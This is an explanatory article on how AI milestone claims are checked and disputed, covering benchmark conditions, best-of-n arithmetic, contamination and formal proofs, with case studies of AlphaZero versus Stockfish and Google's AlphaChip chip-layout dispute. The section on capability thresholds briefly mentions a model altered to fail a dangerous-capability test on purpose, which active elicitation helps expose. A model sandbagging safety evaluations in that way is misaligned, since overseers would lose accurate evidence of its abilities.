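# Contested claims that AI reached a milestone, and their effect on trust

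## What a milestone claim asserts and how it can be checked

A milestone claim is a public statement that an AI system has reached a recognised level of performance or done something for the first time. AI developers make such claims often. Since 2017 they have claimed that their systems beat the best chess engine, laid out computer chips better than engineers, scored at gold-medal level on olympiad problems and proved famous conjectures. The process by which a community decides whether a claim stands is called adjudication, and it can take an afternoon or several years. Sometimes an official judge decides, as at an olympiad, but more often nobody has that job and people reach a verdict through reruns, blog posts and arguments.

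Many of those arguments go in circles because people are disputing different parts of the same announcement. A milestone claim has four parts:

1. the result itself, such as a score, a won match or a proof;
2. the test conditions, meaning everything about the test that affects the score;
3. the comparison that the announcement invites, with human experts, a rival's system or an earlier model;
4. the conclusion about general ability that readers draw, or that the announcer draws for them.

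Suppose a company announces that its model scored 90% on a national accounting exam, on which newly qualified accountants average 70%. Anyone who re-marks the model's paper gets the same score. But the accountants had three hours and no books, while the model had two days and the tax code, and wrote forty versions of every answer, from which a second program picked the best. Someone then gives a group of accountants two days and the tax code, and they average 94%. The result is still correct, but the comparison ("better than accountants") is false. The conclusion that the model could do an accountant's job has even less support, because exams don't test some skills the job requires, such as finding out about a second income that a client forgot to mention.

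### The conditions that readers get wrong

Most AI tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks on which anyone can score a model. A headline usually carries the score and leaves out the conditions. These are the ones that most often differ from what a reader assumes:

- Time. Human contestants work against a clock. A model may get minutes or days, and there is no agreed rate for converting machine time into human time.
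- Computing power. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers put one Claude model through the same set of command-line tasks under six different limits on computing resources. It scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.
- Tools. A model may have web search, a calculator or the ability to run code. It also needs a scaffold, the software that operates it and hands it those tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix.
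- Number of attempts. The developer may let the system produce many answers and submit only the one judged best. This is best-of-n.
- Human help. People may pick the problems, translate them into a form the system can handle, give hints or tidy up the answer.
- Model version. The system in the announcement may be an internal one that the public cannot use. Even a public model varies: Epoch AI found that some companies hosting the same open model returned empty or cut-off answers.
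- Grader. The marks may come from official judges, the developer's own staff, another AI model or an automatic test, and any of these can be wrong.
- The questions. Developers sometimes skip a few. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical trouble. The model may also have met the questions before.

The mathematician Terence Tao drew up a list of this kind for the mathematical olympiad in 2025.

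Anthropic's experiment separates two effects of extra resources. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, more memory mostly stopped the test machines from crashing, and scores moved only within the range of chance. Beyond that, the model began to succeed by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Tests with generous and tight limits therefore measure somewhat different skills. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the set-ups match.

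Outsiders can correct for all this only if developers publish the test conditions, and reporting of these has been poor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, what resources they had and how long they spent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models with that standard and singled out the documentation of elicitation as a weakness across the industry. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing power or further training to get the best performance from a model. Academic reporting is hardly better. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports and found that 49 included a human baseline, a test of people on the same questions. Only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the humans.

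### The arithmetic of many attempts

Best-of-n deserves its own treatment, because its effect can be enormous and the mathematics is short. Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If a perfect judge picks out a right answer whenever there is one, the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

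If a system succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. With twenty attempts it is 99%. An announcement that leaves out the number of attempts can make a system that usually fails look almost infallible.

Real systems gain less than this, partly because judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the developer submits the first answer accepted. Out of 100 attempts, the judge will on average accept 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 71% of the time. Four attempts now produce a right answer 52% of the time instead of 59%, and no number of attempts can raise that above 71%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limit holds whatever the computing budget.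 They also found that weaker models produce more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, so a weak model with unlimited attempts often cannot match a single attempt by a strong model.

The other reason is that attempts are correlated, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. Imagine a test on which the model solves half the problems with probability 0.4 per attempt and can never solve the other half. Its average is still 0.2, but at least one of four attempts succeeds only 44% of the time, since extra attempts can't help on the impossible half. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the textbook formula is an upper bound whenever attempts are correlated. In the data they examined, nearly all the correlation came from this spread in difficulty between problems.

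*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes an experiment that shows both effects in a small model solving school mathematics problems. A single attempt succeeded 20.9% of the time. For 32 attempts, the formula predicts a success rate over 99%, but the model reached 77.2% with a perfect judge. When the experimenters flipped 10% of the judge's verdicts, the success rate fell to 53.1%. With 30% flipped, it was 28.7%, not much better than a single attempt.

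Who or what judged the results therefore matters a lot. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised a model's score on a set of software problems from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. That is a fair measure of what the model can produce, but a programmer without those tests would have 250 candidate fixes and no reliable way to tell which one works.

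### Comparisons and conclusions

Fair comparisons with humans are possible but take work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, comes close to this. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. However, the human score is the best attempt on each task, which makes it a best-of-n score for people. The meaning of "human-level" also depends heavily on which people are tested. *TasteVal* recruited experienced researchers, whereas *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

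The last step, inferring a general ability from a score, is the weakest. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) observes that researchers often don't check this and treat a good score on a mathematics benchmark as proof of general mathematical reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks, more than half of which either used a contested definition of the ability they tested or didn't define it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models across 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same ability. The correlations alone don't show whether the labels mean little or the models differ mainly in one broad ability.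 If the models do differ mainly in one broad ability, a high mathematics score would be evidence of how well a model does other work.

Low scores can also mislead. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on a distinction from psychology between performance (what someone does on a given occasion) and competence (what they are able to do). An awkward test format can hide competence in machines, just as it can in children.

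### Ways of checking

The most direct check is replication, in which somebody else runs the test again. Epoch AI reports, for example, that independent runs match developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. On more complex tests, an outsider has to reproduce the scaffold, the settings and the hosting, and a mismatch may only mean that the outsider got one of these wrong. If the model is not public, outsiders need the developer's cooperation to replicate the result.

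Replication also doesn't rule out contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers were in a model's training data or the model could look them up. A contaminated model will get the same inflated score every time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the exam beforehand. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw the exam. OpenAI's researchers probed models from three companies and got all of them to reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

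Models that search the web can also find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this on all six medical benchmarks it examined. On one of them, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions were online. The effect on overall scores was smaller, at most about 4%.

The usual remedy is a held-out set, which is a set of test questions kept from the developer so that nobody can tune the system to them. A newly written test serves a similar purpose. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers re-created a popular set of school mathematics problems with new questions. A held-out set works only while it stays secret, so it matters who wrote the questions, who paid for them and who has seen them.

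Experts must grade work that has no answer key. They can recognise a correct solution that an automatic test would reject. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed, and the engineers judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, in many cases because the tests rejected working fixes. But expert grading is slow and expensive, and a developer who hires the graders also chooses them. Peer review avoids the last problem because a journal sends the manuscript to independent specialists before publication. However, these referees mostly judge the written argument and seldom rerun the experiments, and their verdict can arrive long after the public has formed an opinion.

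### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics has a stronger check, the formal proof, which is written in a language that a computer program can check step by step. The mathematical cases of 2026 used a program called Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a large shared library of established mathematics. Lean's kernel, the small piece of software at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms. It does not matter whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first. This is about as close as anyone gets to the perfect judge in the best-of-n formula.

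The kernel certifies the formal statement, which may not be the statement people care about. Lean's manual treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of the theorem as separate questions. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with a textbook theorem: every continuous function on a non-empty compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. Two faulty formal versions look plausible at a glance. One omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false because an empty set has no points at which to attain anything. The other swaps the order of "there is a point" and "for every point", which makes the statement trivially true.

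Specialists make such slips too. *h1* (2026) reports an audit of a collection of open problems written in Lean. One entry, a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, omitted the standard requirement that distinct points can be separated. Someone has since disproved that entry in Lean, but the disproof doesn't apply to the actual conjecture.

The checker can also have bugs. Lean's release note of 28 July 2026 describes one that let a deliberately deceptive program get a proof of any theorem accepted, even under the strictest check Lean offered. An independent checker called nanoda did not share this bug. But *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* recounts that a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both checkers, because a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated bug that also let it through. Lean's developers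 have fixed the kernel. Using several checkers written by different people gives broader protection, and Lean's developers listed four in a June 2026 presentation. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger such a bug, but Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones.

If its formal statement matches the intended theorem, a formal proof settles the first part of a milestone claim, the result, more firmly than any other method. It does not settle how much people helped, how much computing the proof took, whether the theorem was new, or what other problems the system could solve.

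### When a claim triggers something

Some milestone claims have consequences written down in advance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at which level of capability, and a capability threshold is a level that triggers duties under that policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies, nine of which used thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and a model that reaches it must have strong safeguards before release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

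A company announcing a record wants a high score, but a company testing for a dangerous ability may prefer a low one. This makes elicitation especially important in safety testing. Users will try many prompts after release, and a thief could retrain a stolen model, so a test that makes little effort to draw out the ability underestimates the danger. METR (2024) adds that active elicitation makes it harder to hide that a model was altered to fail the test on purpose.

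Forecasters have a similar problem when they write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a question or bet comes out yes or no. Metaculus, a forecasting website, tries to word its questions so that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* offer a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant who sees the future perfectly say for certain how the question resolves? "Will an AI pass the accounting exam by 2028?" fails because the clairvoyant would still need to know whether the AI is allowed forty drafts and an open tax code.

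Precise rules can still test for the wrong thing. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

### Trust in the result, the announcer and the field

When people say that an episode damaged trust, they may mean trust in the result, the announcer or the field, and one of these can rise while another falls. In the accounting exam example, if the company printed the conditions in an appendix that the press ignored, readers who later hear about the forty drafts will think less of the headline but have little reason to doubt the company. If the company hid the conditions until an employee leaked them, the 90% is just as sound as in the first case, but the company's next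 announcement deserves much less trust. A company that withdraws a false claim within a day and explains the error loses the result but may end up with a better reputation than it had before.

Trust in the field is broader because it covers AI announcements in general, along with the benchmarks and reviewers behind them. One company can reduce it, even if most of the field has nothing to do with that company, and this also hurts developers who report their test conditions honestly.

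## AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017 to 2018

In December 2017 DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, one of the world's best chess engines. Over about the next eighteen months, experts objected to the test conditions, DeepMind ran a longer test, and volunteers rebuilt the program and entered it in public tournaments.

By 2017, chess engines were already far stronger than any human. Stockfish, a free, open-source engine, had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for such programs. It examined tens of millions of positions per second and scored them with rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described its training in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*,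 a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. They reported that AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish after four hours. The fully trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The same method also produced programs that beat leading engines at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Chess players express differences in strength in Elo points. If a player scores a fraction s of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, the estimated gap is

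400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100, which gives a gap of 100 Elo.

### The objections

Silver and colleagues wrote that they had chosen settings to match computer chess tournaments. People who built and used engines disagreed about nearly all of them:

- Time. Both programs got exactly one minute for every move. In a tournament an engine has a time budget for the whole game, and Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it move quickly in simple positions and think longer in critical ones. A fixed minute made that work useless.
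- Memory. An engine stores positions it has already analysed in a hash table, so that it can reuse the analysis when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second, or 4.2 billion per move, and had a table of only 1GB. Its threads, the calculations it runs in parallel, also share their findings through this table.
- Threads. Stockfish ran 64 of them, far more than its developers had tested properly.
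- Version. Stockfish 8 was a year old. The newest development version was over 40 Elo stronger in fast games between the two.
- Openings. Engines often use an opening book, a stored collection of good early moves. Stockfish had none. AlphaZero had none either, but it had practised the opening in millions of training games.
- Hardware. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks and that nobody else could buy.

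Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, raised every point except the opening book in a statement that Doggers published in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" and expected many more draws under normal conditions. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Klein (2017) quotes the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura calling the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no book, though Nakamura thought AlphaZero would have won anyway by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, wanted to see AlphaZero play a top engine with a good book and to know how strong AlphaZero would be on a home computer. A Stockfish contributor wrote to DeepMind asking for a rematch with the settings corrected.

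Nakamura voiced a popular but mistaken complaint when he told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. AlphaZero played the match on a single machine, and Stockfish's 64 threads were well beyond a laptop. DeepMind used far more computing power for training, with 5,000 TPUs generating games. That is why Romstad called the phrase "4 hours of learning" highly misleading. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip.

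In January 2018, Kai Laskos, a regular on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, ran tests at home to see how much the settings had mattered. In *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, Laskos describes 1,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one with a suitable hash table and one with a table 128 times smaller. The copy with more memory finished 43 Elo ahead. Laskos then used a Stockfish with four times the normal thinking time as a stand-in for AlphaZero. It beat an ordinary copy by 19 wins to 1, with 20 draws. When the ordinary copy was given an opening book, control of its own clock and endgame tables (which list the perfect move in positions with few pieces), the stand-in won by only 3 to 2, with 35 draws. These were small matches on one thread, and the book was especially good against Stockfish, so the numbers don't carry over to DeepMind's match, but they do show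 that the missing features could plausibly account for much of the margin.

A year later, Matthew Lai of the AlphaZero team explained the memory setting in the TalkChess thread *Alphazero news* (2018). He said the team had chosen 1GB early on so that it could run many small games on one machine, and nobody noticed the setting was still in place until they checked the configuration to write the paper. Lai, the only team member familiar with conventional engines, took the blame. By his account, DeepMind knew about the problem before it released the preprint. It disclosed the figure, which allowed outsiders to spot the handicap, but did not say it was a mistake.

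### The longer match

DeepMind played a new match in early 2018. That December, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a smaller but still clear win in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a peer-reviewed paper in *Science*.

| | Preprint match | Main match in *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
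| Estimated gap | 100 Elo | 52 Elo |
| Time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours per side, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1GB | 32GB |
| Opening book | None | None |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish's settings now copied those of the 2016 TCEC final, including endgame tables. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84% and AlphaZero still won, so both Romstad and Nakamura turned out to be right. AlphaZero's lead fell from 100 to 52 Elo, but the drop doesn't measure how unfair the first match was, because DeepMind changed several conditions at once and longer thinking time alone tends to produce more draws.

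The main match corrected the time control, memory and thread settings, and DeepMind addressed the Stockfish version and the opening book in separate matches. AlphaZero beat the development version of Stockfish from 13 January 2018. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) describes the results as virtually identical to those against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish that used a strong opening book, although Stockfish won a substantial number of those games when it played White and so moved first.

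DeepMind partly answered the hardware objection. Silver and colleagues wrote that each program ran on the kind of hardware it was designed for, and that one of their TPUs was roughly as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. There is no fair way to compare such chips with ordinary processors. But DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish, which has much the same effect as a slower machine. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time and fell behind only at a thirtieth, so the result did not depend on a modest hardware advantage.

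The choice of opening positions remained in dispute. Engines that always begin from the normal starting position tend to repeat themselves, so 1,000 such games provide less information than 1,000 varied ones. Tournament organisers therefore make both engines start from a varied set of openings. DeepMind played 100 games from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final, and AlphaZero won 17, lost 8 and drew 75. That is a gap of only 31 Elo, and if the two engines were equally strong, AlphaZero would still win 17 or more of 25 decisive games about 5% of the time.

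Lai argued that many of these openings favour one side so heavily that they hide differences in strength. Laskos replied that Stockfish 8 had beaten the engine Houdini by the same score from the same openings, so either that win was an accident or the openings can reveal differences in strength. Laskos offered an even bet that the newly released Stockfish 10 would beat AlphaZero from those positions. The bet was reasonable, but nobody outside DeepMind could settle it, because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. In another part of the *Alphazero news* thread, Lai said AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems and that the algorithms mattered more than the code. DeepMind had published the algorithms in detail, with pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code form), so that others could replicate them.

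Most of the chess world was satisfied. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, called the evidence of AlphaZero's superiority seemingly conclusive and listed only Stockfish 10 and the hardware as remaining grounds for doubt. Even Laskos, who kept rejecting the 1,000-game match as a measure of strength, wrote in a later post that AlphaZero and the paper were "great".

### Leela Chess Zero

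Romstad suggested in December 2017 that volunteers with a large network of computers might be able to build a program like AlphaZero. The first version of Leela Chess Zero came out a month later. The project's leader, Gary Linscott, was also a Stockfish developer, and the project adapted Leela Zero, an open-source program that already used DeepMind's method to play Go.

The volunteers had to turn a published description into working code. At the centre of the method is a neural network that takes a chess position and produces two things: p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search uses these numbers to explore the most promising lines and arrives at improved move probabilities, π. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way and records the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

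(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared term falls as the network gets better at predicting results. The other term falls as the network's immediate guesses come closer to the moves that the search prefers. A better network improves the search, and the better search supplies better moves for the network to learn from. DeepMind had thousands of TPUs for this cycle, while Leela relied on volunteers' computers.

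The preprint left out some important details. The Leela project's blog post *Leela in December* (2019) recorded what the volunteers had learned from the later *Science* paper. For example, AlphaZero's search treated any move it had not yet evaluated as losing, whereas Leela had been estimating a value from the previous position. The team ran experiments and concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good". Leela's rating fell temporarily while it was retraining from scratch, and one user in the *Alphazero news* thread took this as proof that nobody could trust what Google had published.

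Tournament results soon countered that charge. In February 2019 Leela lost the TCEC final to Stockfish by one game, with 9 wins, 10 losses and 81 draws. In May it won the next final by 14 wins to 7, with 79 draws, and became the first neural-network engine to take the title. It won again in April 2020, by 17 wins to 12. These margins are small. If the two engines were equally strong, Leela would still do at least as well as 14 to 7 about 9% of the time. But to show that the method worked, Leela only had to play at the level of the best conventional engine, and three close finals against Stockfish in a little over a year are strong evidence that it did.

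### What settled the matter

The second match and the replication were both necessary because they tested different parts of the claim. Only DeepMind had AlphaZero, so only DeepMind could show that it beat a properly configured Stockfish. The second match persuaded most critics that it did, but outsiders could check little apart from the 210 games DeepMind released. Anyone who thought DeepMind had cheated in the first match had no strong reason to believe the new results.

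Leela's results required no such trust. Its code was public, independent organisers ran the games, and a Stockfish developer had led the project. The results confirmed the more important part of the claim, that a program can start from the rules alone and learn to play as well as the best engines. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) describes Leela as a reproduction of AlphaZero, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. Leela could not confirm AlphaZero's exact scores, because it was a different program that played later versions of Stockfish on different hardware. Nobody outside DeepMind has checked those scores, and the 28–0 result is weak evidence of how the two programs compared under normal conditions.

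The episode probably left DeepMind with a better reputation among chess programmers than it had in early 2018. The critics had been right about the settings, but DeepMind fixed most of them, explained its choices and published enough for a rival project to succeed. According to TCEC's report on its sixteenth final, the organisers even took some of the openings from AlphaZero's games against Stockfish.

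Stockfish regained the TCEC title in 2020, the year it adopted its own neural network for judging positions, and has won the tournament's main events ever since. As of November 2026, it is the strongest engine that runs on ordinary processors, with an estimated rating of 3650 Elo.

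## Google's claim of superhuman chip layout, 2020 to 2026

In April 2020 Google researchers announced that a program could lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Google has since used it, now under the name AlphaChip, in several generations of its own chips. Outsiders have not reproduced the claimed advantage. The dispute remains unsettled after six years of critiques, a lawsuit and a journal investigation, whereas most critics of AlphaZero accepted its results within about a year.

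### How AlphaChip places memory blocks

Engineers divide a chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block may contain a few hundred macros (large ready-made components, mostly memory) and up to millions of standard cells (tiny components that do the logic). Engineers usually place the macros first. Placing connected components far apart requires longer wires, which delay signals and use more power. But packing components too closely causes congestion, meaning there isn't enough room for the wires.

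AlphaChip divides the block into a grid and places the macros one at a time. When the last macro is down, a conventional algorithm arranges clusters of standard cells around them. Wiring the whole block after every attempt would take too long, so the program calculates a quick estimate of quality called the proxy cost. With the weights that Google engineers recommended to outside testers, it is

wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

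A lower cost is better, so the program's reward is the negative of the cost. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first system to treat macro placement as a reinforcement-learning problem but criticises it for needing too many attempts to learn.

Pre-training is meant to reduce that number. The program trains on other blocks before it starts on a new one, so it doesn't have to learn placement from scratch each time.

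### The claim in *Nature*

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) published the method in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. They wrote that chip layout took engineers months of intense effort, and that their method took under six hours and produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

The paper's main table compares AlphaChip with human engineers on five blocks. AlphaChip's slowest signal was less late than the engineers' on all five. It used less wire on three and less power on three. Its total lateness, summed over all late signals, was lower on only two. On one block that total was 170 nanoseconds against the engineers' 98, which is hard to call comparable. Overall, the table shows that AlphaChip was competitive and led consistently on one measure. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer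 chip design* went further and called the layouts "superhuman".

The six-hour figure excludes 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks, although Google can reuse that pre-training for many later blocks. The paper did not report how many engineers had worked on the human layouts, or how long they spent on each.

Google released neither code nor data with the paper. In January 2022 it published most of the code under the name Circuit Training, but supplied two parts, including the calculation of the proxy cost, only as programs that outsiders could run but not read. It kept the blocks from its TPUs secret. The one public test design from the paper was Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros.

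### The internal critique and the lawsuit

The first detailed challenge came from inside Google. Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager whose duties included evaluating the project, wrote a paper called *Stronger Baselines* with several colleagues. They argued that, when properly set up, a 1980s method called simulated annealing beat AlphaChip.

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and accepts a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Early on, this lets the program get out of a mediocre layout by temporarily making it worse. Mirhoseini and colleagues had also compared AlphaChip with annealing, so the dispute was about how well they had done the comparison.

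A Google committee refused to let Chatterjee's group publish. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote the committee's finding that the group's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved simulated annealing. Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022.

Chatterjee sued for wrongful termination, alleging that Google had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. In the complaint, he said that Google was negotiating a large cloud-computing deal at the time and that subordinates of Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper, chaired the committee. Google filed a declaration in which an investigator said that Chatterjee had suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it.

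In July 2023 a California judge tentatively rejected Google's request to throw out the main claims, as Bloomberg reported in *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). In such a ruling, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court decided whether Google had retaliated or whether AlphaChip worked as claimed.

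### The 2023 replication and Google's reply

Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, led the main outside test. Kahng had written the commentary that *Nature* published alongside the original paper and had helped create RePlAce, an academic program that the paper used as a baseline.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues presented *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* at a chip-design conference in 2023. They ran Google's code, reconstructed the hidden parts, and compared AlphaChip with annealing, RePlAce, commercial software and human experts on open processor designs. AlphaChip did not beat the existing methods overall, though it did better than RePlAce.

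In *The False Dawn* (2023), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined these results with those of *Stronger Baselines*. He concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that errors had substantially undermined the integrity of the *Nature* paper. In a revised version, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, he accused Google's researchers of cherry-picking and misreporting.

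Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego group had tested a crippled version of AlphaChip:

- The group had skipped pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, they said, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version produced in six.
- It had used 26 parallel processes to gather practice experience, whereas Google had used 512, and half as many graphics processors.
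- It had stopped training before the program finished learning.
- It had tested designs for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, which is much older than the sub-7-nanometre technology in Google's paper and presents different layout problems.

These objections were serious, and the lack of pre-training alone meant that the 2023 results could not refute the claim. But Google had invited the omission by stating in its documentation that training from scratch on Ariane gave results "comparable or better" than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues answer that the code always supported pre-training, which just means running the code on several examples. But Google had not released its pre-training scripts or the 20 blocks it had used for pre-training.

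Goldie and colleagues also attacked Markov's independence. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-authored *Stronger Baselines*, yet presented it as a separate evaluation without disclosing either fact. In 2026 the magazine's publisher attached a notice saying it was investigating the article's content and disclosures. The undisclosed interests are a good reason to distrust Markov's accusations of misconduct, for which Goldie and colleagues say Markov offered no evidence, but those interests do not affect the San Diego group's measurements.

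### The argument over starting positions

Before AlphaChip ran, commercial software from Synopsys produced rough positions for a block's components. Google used these positions to group standard cells into clusters, a step missing from the *Nature* paper. Critics suspected that the commercial software had done part of the work credited to AlphaChip.

In 2023, the San Diego group tested how much AlphaChip depended on starting positions by placing all the components at a single point before the grouping step. AlphaChip's layouts then had up to 10% more wire. Goldie and colleagues called the test contrived, because it produced badly formed clusters and the learning program was never given the starting positions. In their own test on a TPU block, they grouped the cells without any starting positions. The estimated wirelength fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133, and total lateness rose slightly.

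When the San Diego group repeated its experiment with newer code and a 7-nanometre version of Ariane, removing the positions did no harm. The wires were 5% shorter, though this was a single run and results vary from run to run. Google was probably right that the positions give AlphaChip little advantage, but the paper should have disclosed them, as its critics said.

### The retest with pre-training

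In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, which let the San Diego group answer the main objection directly. The group published its results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

The group adapted Google's pre-trained program to each test design, used 256 processes to gather experience, doubled the recommended length of training and added 7-nanometre designs. It also improved its annealing program, which now ran 80 copies in parallel and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. The main test had nine cases, with three open processor designs each laid out in three manufacturing technologies. Commercial software then fully wired every layout, so the comparison did not depend on the proxy cost.

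The table shows how often each alternative beat the pre-trained AlphaChip in those nine cases. The last column gives the computing each used on one of the larger designs, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. AlphaChip used 21,507 processor-hours on that design.

| Alternative | Less wire | Less total lateness | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 896 |
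| RePlAce | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial software | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | None (under 12 hours of work) |

The comparison with human experts most weakens the claim of "superhuman" layout, because the experts had less total lateness in every case. The comparison with annealing is closer than the critics' summaries suggest, since AlphaChip had less total lateness in five of nine cases. But annealing used about a twenty-fourth of the computing.

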